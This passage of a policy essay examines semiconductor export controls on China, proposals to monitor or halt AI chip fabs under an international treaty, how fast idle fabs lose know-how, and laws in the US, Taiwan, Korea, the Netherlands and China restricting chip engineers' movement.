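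The Dutch government opposes the bill. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament in November that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if it passed. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If Congress passes the bill, the Dutch plan both to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to a Reuters report cited in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026). A servicing ban would depend heavily on Dutch cooperation, because ASML's engineers and most of its parts are outside American control. Imposing one over Dutch objections could lose Washington some of the goodwill that has kept EUV out of China.

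### Leaks and substitutes

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that controls on hardware are futile. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. The model matched or beat leading open models on several tests, although Tencent trained it on Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip that American rules then allowed Nvidia to sell in China. Tencent made up for the weaker chip in software by splitting the model into specialised parts so that only some of them work on any one input, calculating with lower-precision numbers, and spreading the model across many chips.

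Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of banned chips in Tencent's published code. The training scripts use a library that runs only on Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia's older chips don't support, and a fast method of passing data between chips that Nvidia enables only on its data-centre models. Together, these narrow the possible chips to a few types. In 2024 work on other models, Tencent named the A100 and H100, which American rules had already barred from sale to China. Chinese companies can get access to such chips by stockpiling before a ban, buying through resellers or subsidiaries, or renting time on machines abroad.

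The Tencent case is better evidence that Washington set its limits too loosely than that chips don't matter. An American company can use the same software methods and, with ten times as many chips, train a much larger model. Chip smuggling also doesn't show that equipment is as easy to smuggle, because an EUV machine weighs more than 150 tonnes and its maker knows where it is. A ban on parts would be easier to evade than a ban on machines, because parts are easier to hide. CSIS describes Chinese buyers who labelled precision components as waste to get them through customs, and others who set up shell companies faster than American officials could list them.

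The other objection is that controls speed up Chinese toolmaking. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would do this (Reuters, cited in Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). He has a motive to say so because ASML would lose sales, but the fast-growing share of Chinese machines in Chinese fabs supports his claim. China wanted its own equipment industry long before 2022, but a chipmaker that can buy the best foreign machines has little reason to use worse local ones. CSIS adds that losing sales in China leaves American toolmakers with less money for research.

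This objection is strong for etching and deposition, where Chinese firms can take over the business quickly, and weak for EUV, where experts doubt that China can have a viable machine within a decade. Immersion lithography falls in between. A ban on immersion machines would hurt SMIC for some years, but it would also guarantee customers for the state-owned Shanghai company that has just begun making them.

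Some uses of compute governance will work only if chipmaking stays concentrated well into the 2030s. For example, treaty inspectors would like chips that can report how much computing they have done. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough to be useful. Even if companies began now, the features would not be common until 2032 to 2034, and Ansari warns that chipmaking may be less concentrated by then. The experts' doubts about Chinese EUV suggest there is just enough time for leading-edge chips, but there is already too little for 7 nm chips made in China, unless China joins the agreement.

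### Proposals to monitor or shut fabs

Some researchers want China to take part in controlling AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and put nearly all AI chips in monitored data centres. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction.

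Inspectors would track new chips from the production of the HBM and processor dies through installation. Any fab they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell each other chips fairly freely, but selling a chipmaking machine would require consent from both Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues treat machines more strictly because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep supplying a country for much longer after it leaves the treaty. The two governments could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without being a member, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

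The draft would also restrict researching, teaching and publishing better ways of making AI chips. Monitoring is practical only because chipmaking is complicated and concentrated, so a simpler method would undermine the treaty. This restriction is in effect a control on know-how, and it would be hard to apply. Engineers raise yields by running experiments on the production line, and officials would have to decide which experiments maintain a process and which improve it. If they banned too many, yields would gradually fall even at fabs that the treaty allowed to run.

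Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a simpler plan: a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival governments would only need to check that certain fabs had stopped, not inspect what anyone's chips were doing. They think the plan could delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted soon enough. They consider the technology for verifying a shutdown ready, since satellite images and electricity use would reveal a working fab, but think methods for inspecting a fab that is still running need more development.

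If governments want to be able to restart a fab, electricity use is a less reliable sign that it has stopped making chips. Its owner would keep the pumps and air filters running, because losing power can damage a fab, as a power cut did at Samsung's Texas plant. The idle fab would still use a good deal of power, so foreign governments would probably need inspectors inside.

### How fast a fab would forget

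Barnett and colleagues list reversibility among the things that the designers of a halt must consider. Engineers could keep the machines clean, but their skills might fade. Learning curves based on cumulative output assume that a firm never forgets. Studies of forgetting instead measure experience as:

experience now = λ × experience last month + this month's output

λ is the share of experience that survives a month. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, estimated it from the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Their results imply a λ of about 0.75, so a yard that stopped building would have had 3% of its experience left after a year. Thompson (2007) used better records of the same shipbuilding and found a much slower loss, roughly 4–6% a month. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*,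 studied Lockheed's TriStar airliner, for which labour per aircraft rose after the company cut production in the 1970s. He estimated a loss of about 4% a month, or 39% a year.

The table applies these rates to a fab that stops completely. Before the stop, the fab has 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and 45% of its 8 cm² processors work. Defect density then rises as experience shrinks, following the learning curve from the hiring studies with a learning speed of 0.30.

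| Experience lost each month | Experience left after one year | Yield on restart after one year | Yield on restart after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (Benkard) | 61% | 40% | 19% |
| 5% (Thompson) | 54% | 38% | 13% |
| 25% (Argote and colleagues) | 3% | 10% | 0% |

Thompson's and Benkard's rates are more believable for a fab, but they may still be too high, because shipyards and aircraft plants relied on manual workers and laid many of them off, while a fab keeps its recipes and measurements on file. The table also leaves out damage to idle machines and the movement of suppliers' staff to other work, both of which would lower yields. A one-year pause therefore looks easy to reverse. After a five-year pause, a fab might restart with less than half its old output of AI processors and would need many months of production to recover.

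Written records don't always help, because they can leave out details that nobody knew were important. American weapons makers stopped producing Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, in 1989 and decided around 2000 to make it again. By then, most of the people who had made it were gone and the records were sparse. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was still wrong. They eventually found that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, and their cleaner modern method removed it. Nobody had known the impurity mattered when the old plant was running. The engineers did not succeed until 2008.

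Losing know-how could also help a treaty work, because a country that broke the agreement would need time to relearn how to make chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the whole chip supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild it. They decided against dismantling it, partly because people would lose the benefits of AI chips and partly because they trust inspectors to catch violations. The delay would also affect every other country once the danger had passed. And a country that secretly kept one small production line running would gain an advantage, since it would keep much of its skill while its rivals lost theirs.

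A narrower ban would avoid most of this problem. Scher and colleagues say AI processors are easy to tell from phone chips by their large memory and specialised circuits. Both are made on the same production lines, so if a treaty stopped only AI processors, TSMC's engineers could keep practising on phone chips. Restarting AI processor production would then take little more than new masks, HBM, packaging and the four to five months that a wafer spends in production. A quick restart would be convenient when the ban ended, but it would also give inspectors less than half a year to notice a violation.

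Engineers who develop new processes would lose more of their skill than those who run existing ones. If the treaty also banned research into better chipmaking, the developers would have no way to practise, even if the fabs kept making phone chips. After ten years, many of the people who developed the 2 nm process would have retired or moved to other work, and their successors would have to learn from records how to develop a new one.

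## Controls on the movement of engineers

Most governments worry more about rivals hiring their chip engineers than about the engineers forgetting their skills. They try to prevent such hiring with talent-flow controls, which are laws and rules on where engineers may work, whom they may help and what they may take with them. DIGITIMES's *From free flow to tight control* (2026) reported in August that Taiwan, China and the United States were all tightening these controls. Most of the controls restrict particular kinds of help, the taking of secrets, or the companies that do the hiring, and few forbid an engineer to change jobs. An engineer who carries her know-how only in her head can therefore often change jobs without breaking any of them.

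### Americans at Chinese fabs

American export controls normally apply to goods, software and technology. Until 2022 a Chinese fab could buy a Japanese machine with no American content, and an American engineer could install it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ended that in October 2022, when its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended the controls to people. A "US person" now needs a licence to ship, install or service an item, or to facilitate its shipment, if they know that it will help a fab in China develop or produce advanced chips. The rule originally defined these as logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, DRAM at 18 nm and below, and flash memory with 128 layers or more. Georgi, Hassoun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prohibited US Person Activities* that the rule covers items to which American export law does not otherwise apply.

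"US persons" include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, according to *US Drops New Export Controls*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The rule applies to them abroad too, and breaking export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The rule doesn't ban employment as such, so an American could still run the payroll at SMIC, but the firm expected it to become very difficult, if not impossible, for Americans to do engineering research or technical support for Chinese chip companies.

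Americans working at Chinese chip companies had five days to decide how to respond to the US sanctions. Evertiq's *The impact of US sanctions on the Chinese semiconductor landscape*, which relays the market research firm IDTechEx, describes reported resignations at YMTC, CXMT and two other Chinese companies, while American toolmakers withdrew staff from YMTC and elsewhere. It also gives an estimate of 43 American executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. The founder of AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of etching machines, and at least six of his senior colleagues were American citizens.

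AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, stayed, and the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many others left, stayed or changed citizenship, but a founder gives up far more by leaving than a service engineer whom Applied Materials can send to another customer. The rule therefore probably had the most effect on visiting engineers and employees with good prospects elsewhere, and the least on people who had built Chinese companies. It did not apply to Liang Mong-song, who is Taiwanese.

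The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) objected that the controls were unilateral. Foreign toolmakers also had to work out which of their staff were American. A year later, Washington partly accepted the objection and revised the rule to avoid "unduly undermining" (quoted by Mondaq) Americans' ability to work for companies based in the United States and close allies. Since then, Americans at ASML have been able to service machines in China that the Dutch government allows ASML to service, but Americans at SMIC still need a licence to work on the same machines.

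### Foreign engineers in American fabs

A much older American control applies inside the United States. If an engineer in Arizona shows a controlled recipe to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, and the company needs a licence before the recipe is shared. Permanent residents and published research are exempt. The government enforces the rule partly through visas, since an employer who sponsors a foreign engineer must certify whether the job requires a licence.

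The US government left deemed exports, meaning the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals in the United States, out of its main chip controls in 2022 and 2023. In September 2024 it required licences for deemed exports of technology to make gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use at 2 nm, but it exempted companies' existing foreign employees. Stricter rules would have hurt American fabs first, because they depend on foreign engineers.

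The two American controls leave a gap. A Chinese engineer at Intel who gets a green card may learn anything her job requires. If she then joins SMIC, the US-persons rule applies to her, but she can escape it by giving up the green card. She would still break export law by passing on controlled technology, but American officials would have difficulty detecting it.

### What Taiwan forbids

Taiwan's heaviest penalties are for taking secrets. A 2022 amendment to its National Security Act set maximum penalties of 12 years in prison and a NT$100 million (about $3 million) fine for leaking "national core critical technologies". The government's first list of these, in December 2023, had 22 items (Mao, Yu and Tien, 2026, in *Investing In... 2026*), including chipmaking at 14 nm and below. Prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming under this act with passing TSMC's 2 nm files to Tokyo Electron, a supplier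 from a friendly country.

Taiwan also requires people who have worked on government-funded research into core technologies within the past three years to get approval before entering mainland China, according to Mao and colleagues. TSMC pays for nearly all of its own process research, so most of its engineers seem free to take a job in Shanghai as long as they bring no secrets with them. If the knowledge that matters is tacit, this leaves a large gap in the controls.

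The third control applies to employers. A Chinese company needs a permit to operate in Taiwan, and Taiwan bars Chinese investment in chip design, according to The Standard's *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high tech talent* (2026). The 2022 amendments also banned Chinese companies from operating through foreign shell companies or nominees without permission, as Winston & Strawn's *Taiwan's MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching* explains. Offenders face up to three years in prison or a fine of up to NT$25 million.

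### Raids and convictions

Taiwan's investigators spend most of their effort on unlicensed employers. Between 13 July and 4 August 2026, 330 agents searched 64 sites and questioned 114 people about 17 Chinese companies. In the summer of 2025, they searched 70 sites and questioned 120 people about 16 companies, according to Taipei Times. An investigator said there are usually 25 to 30 such cases a year.

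*166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) reports figures that the Investigation Bureau gave to Kinling Lo of the news site Rest of World. In six years, the bureau completed 166 investigations into technology companies that allegedly hid ties to China, and 67 into trade secrets. Lo found court judgments in 36 of the cases. All 36 were convictions for running a business without approval, and 33 of the companies did research or chip design. The true number of convictions may be higher, since a case becomes public only when a court rules. Prosecutors are still bringing such charges, and in October they asked for 18 months in prison for a man accused of running an unregistered office for a Chinese chip company (*Man indicted for running unregistered office for Chinese chip firm*, Focus Taiwan, 2026).

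Cheng Lun Huang, a senior prosecutor in Hsinchu, told Lo that the charge is usually about permits because it is much easier to prove that a company lacks a permit than that it stole a trade secret. His office prosecutes about 70% of its cases of illegal Chinese operations and about 20% of its trade-secret cases.

These numbers are weak evidence about fabs, because chip designers can work for a company in Nanjing from a desk in Hsinchu, while process engineers need a production line. The companies named in August included a battery maker and a carbon-fibre firm. The one closest to chip production was ACM Research Shanghai, which makes wafer-cleaning machines. According to Taipei Times, prosecutors also accused the equipment maker Naura in 2024 of illegally recruiting engineers who worked on chip machinery, which Naura denied.

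The figures also don't show whether the raids deter anyone. Edwards reports that the campaign peaked in 2021 with raids on 100 companies. But an official quoted by Taipei Times in April 2022 described probes into about 100 companies. The official separately counted another 27 that investigators had raided or whose owners they had questioned, and seven prosecuted since the start of 2021. If Edwards counted the probes as raids, much of the apparent decline since 2021 didn't happen. Hui He, who leads chip research in China for the consultancy Omdia, thinks poaching has slowed in the last three to five years, partly because of tighter rules and partly because China has trained more of its own engineers.

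A rough calculation suggests why penalties alone may not be enough to deter engineers. John Chen, a director of a Taiwanese chip design company, told Lo that Chinese offers are often five times a Taiwanese salary. An engineer on TSMC's average pay of $136,000 who took such an offer for four years would gain about $2.2 million. If she had a one-in-ten chance of going to prison for three years, she would have to value each year of freedom at over $7 million to refuse. With a 12-year sentence, the figure falls to $1.8 million. Hsu, interviewed by Resilience Media, says that under the old penalties people thought they could make a million dollars and serve only two years. Longer sentences change that calculation for an engineer who steals files, but one who takes none has a close to zero chance of prison whatever the maximum sentence is.

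### South Korea and the Netherlands

Under South Korea's industrial technology law, the government designates "national core technologies", including advanced memory processes, and anyone who illegally takes one abroad faces at least three years in prison. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 raised the maximum fine from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.5 million) and made brokers who arrange leaks liable too. Prosecutors now have to show only that the accused knew the technology would go abroad, not that this was the purpose. A separate 2022 law lets companies sign agreements with their key specialists that restrict moves to foreign competitors.

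Korean police counted 27 leaks of technology abroad in 2024, 20 of them to China. For years the courts were lenient. Of the 33 cases under the industrial technology law that reached a first verdict in 2021, 20 ended in acquittal, nine in suspended sentences, two in fines and two in prison, according to the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby. Courts have since given longer sentences, including seven years for Jeon, the former Samsung manager at CXMT. But in 2024 a trial court gave only 18 months to a former SK Hynix employee who had printed thousands of pages before moving to Huawei.

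Korean companies also use civil courts against people who have taken nothing. An SK Hynix engineer who worked on HBM design had agreed not to join a competitor for two years after leaving. He left in July 2022 and went to Micron. In early March 2024 a Seoul court ordered him to stop working there until late July. By then 20 months of the ban had passed, so Micron had probably already learnt much of what he could teach it. The law made no distinction between Micron, an American company, and a Chinese competitor such as CXMT.

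A bill that the Dutch government published for consultation in April 2025 would screen researchers and master's students before they get access to sensitive technology at universities and research institutes. The government estimates that this would cover about 8,000 people a year. The bill would apply to every nationality, including the Dutch, partly to avoid discrimination. Universities objected that it was too broad and too slow. It would not cover ASML's staff, although Huawei's recruiters have been approaching the company's engineers. Dutch prosecutors can use other laws against engineers who leak technology. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian former ASML engineer to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia.

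### China's exit bans

Chinese companies recruit abroad, but Beijing also restricts its own citizens' travel. Rules in force since 15 September 2026 allow officials to bar a citizen from leaving if he has violated technology import or export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (Associated Press, on ABC News, 2026). Someone who commits crimes against national security while abroad can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after returning. The internet regulator said the measures would not affect people with legitimate reasons to travel.

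The threshold appears lower in other accounts. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) cites the state-run China Daily as saying that the bans apply to people "suspected" of such violations. It adds that Beijing had reportedly already stopped senior AI engineers from travelling, for fear that Western companies would poach them.

Exit bans protect less in chips than they would in AI, because few foreign companies need SMIC's methods for printing fine lines without EUV. The bans could even make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit abroad, because an ASML engineer thinking of moving to Shenzhen now has to consider that he may be barred from leaving over what he learns there.

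### How people get around the rules

Employers use front companies because Taiwan's licensing rule is effective against those that use their own names. Gongjin, a Chinese maker of networking equipment, first applied for a permit and was refused over alleged military ties, so prosecutors say it returned through a foreign corporate structure with a Japanese national as its representative. SMIC used a Samoan company as its front.

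In 2020 a 32-year-old chip designer in Hsinchu joined Blue Ocean Smart System, which he understood to be American, for $120,000 a year. He later noticed that everyone in his weekly meetings was in Nanjing. By the time investigators raided the office in August 2021, he had been sending designs to mainland China for more than a year without going there. Remote work suits design and software. It could also help a fab with yield analysis, since a specialist can read a wafer map from anywhere, but physical tasks such as seating a chamber seal have to be done on site.

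Retired engineers are harder to control because their contracts have usually expired, and several of the ASML veterans in Shenzhen were retired. An engineer can also move first to a third country whose government has no such rules. Shirley Ze Yu, a political economist, wrote in the South China Morning Post's *The US-China tech race is really a chip talent war* that nearly two-thirds of graduate students in electrical engineering and computer science in the United States are foreign, and that many come from countries with no stake in the contest with China. She wrote that Washington could bar Chinese students but could hardly also bar those from Saudi Arabia or Vietnam.

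Controls also come too late for people who have already moved. In Taipei Times, Liao Ming-hui, a researcher at a Taiwanese economics institute, cites the Chinese start-up SEIDA as evidence that talent leaks out despite American bans. SEIDA hired specialists from Siemens who work on optical proximity correction, software that distorts the pattern on a mask so that it prints correctly. This software is very important to a fab without EUV. But SEIDA dates from 2021, before Washington controlled what Americans could do for Chinese fabs, so it is stronger evidence that the controls came too late.

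### Objections

Many engineers and lawyers think people should be free to sell their skills. An engineer's knowledge of how to run an etching chamber is most of what she has to offer an employer, and because the field moves fast, a two-year ban on using it can end her career. California refuses to enforce agreements not to join a competitor, and many economists think this helped Silicon Valley grow. Taiwan's chip industry began with engineers who had trained at RCA and managers who came home from American companies. Hui He told Lo that Chinese firms hired in Taiwan for ordinary commercial reasons and that Western and Taiwanese chip companies hire locally in China.

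Employees may also not know who they work for. Vincent Huang, a lawyer who has represented more than a dozen people summoned by Taiwan's investigators, said some struggled to prove that they had no way to check where their employer's money came from. The Blue Ocean designer later turned down another small company for fear of the same thing. Many legitimate start-ups presumably lose applicants this way.

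Suspicion of espionage has also fallen disproportionately on people of Chinese heritage. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. MIT Technology Review found that nearly 90% of the roughly 150 people charged were of Chinese heritage, and that only about a quarter of those charged had been convicted by late 2021. In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023, 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. If even a few of them took chipmaking skills to China, the programme contributed to the technology transfer it was meant to prevent.

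These objections apply much more strongly to some controls than others. A law against copying recipes punishes engineers for something they can choose not to do. Rules based on citizenship or birthplace burden thousands of people who would never have helped SMIC, and still miss people who would help it but hold a passport the rules don't cover. The US-persons rule is easier to defend than this suggests, because it restricts what people do for a few advanced fabs and doesn't single out Americans of Chinese descent, though they were the Americans most likely to be working there.

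### Visas and pay

Governments can also compete for engineers. CSET estimated in 2022 that new American fabs would need at least 3,500 skilled foreign workers, and TSMC has sent about 2,000 people to Phoenix. The H-1B, the main American work visa for graduates, is capped at 85,000 new holders a year across all industries, and companies enter a lottery for it. In September 2025 the Trump administration added a $100,000 fee for many applicants from abroad. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, had proposed a separate visa for 10,000 chip workers a year, which companies would bid for at auction.

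Immigration officers can quickly undo such efforts. In the same month, they detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant under construction in Georgia, many of whom were there to install equipment. Fabs also need foreign workers to install equipment. The Netherlands faced a similar problem when parliament voted to cut a tax break for skilled migrants. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned in early 2024 that the company would grow elsewhere if it could not hire foreigners, and the government later reversed much of the cut.

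Attracting engineers restricts nobody's freedom, but unlike controls, it leaves their old colleagues free to take the same skills to SMIC. To deny SMIC a skill through visas, the United States would have to attract almost everyone who has it, while SMIC needs only a handful. TSMC would face the same problem if it tried to match SMIC's pay. Matching a fivefold offer for the 10,000 or so engineers who might be essential to 100,000 wafers a month would cost TSMC about $5.4 billion a year, over 4% of its revenue. SMIC could hire 50 of them at that rate for $34 million a year. A 50% rise for all 10,000 would cost TSMC about $680 million a year and would probably keep most of them, since many people would rather not move their families for money.

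More American visas for engineers could also hurt Taiwan, which already has a severe talent shortage, according to the Taipei Times. But if Taiwan were occupied, engineers who had left would be out of the occupier's reach.

| Measure | Documents | One engineer who moves | A whole team | Service visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-persons rule | Not its purpose | Stops some Americans | Stops only its American members | Mostly a matter for equipment rules since 2023 |
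| Deemed-export licences | Limit access inside the United States | No effect after access | No effect after access | No effect |
| Taiwanese and Korean secrets laws | Strong if prosecutors can prove theft | Weak if he takes no files | Weak if they pool their memories | No effect |
| Taiwan's permits for Chinese employers | Little effect | Make recruitment harder | Strongest against an office in Taiwan | Little effect |
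| Dutch screening bill | Would limit access at universities | No effect on company staff | No effect on company staff | No effect |
| Visas and better pay | Little effect | Keep those who accept | Could keep a team together | Let toolmakers' staff reach allied fabs |

Teams like the one at CXMT are the hardest to stop, because preventing one from forming means stopping each member individually, when each is just a well-paid engineer changing jobs.

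South Korea probably has the most to protect with these controls this year, because SK Hynix employs many of the people who could teach CXMT to stack HBM. The company's main defence may turn out to be its bonuses. In September 2025 it agreed with its union to pay staff a tenth of its operating profit, and the AI boom has made the bonuses so large that a Chinese recruiter would have to offer far more than twice an engineer's old salary.
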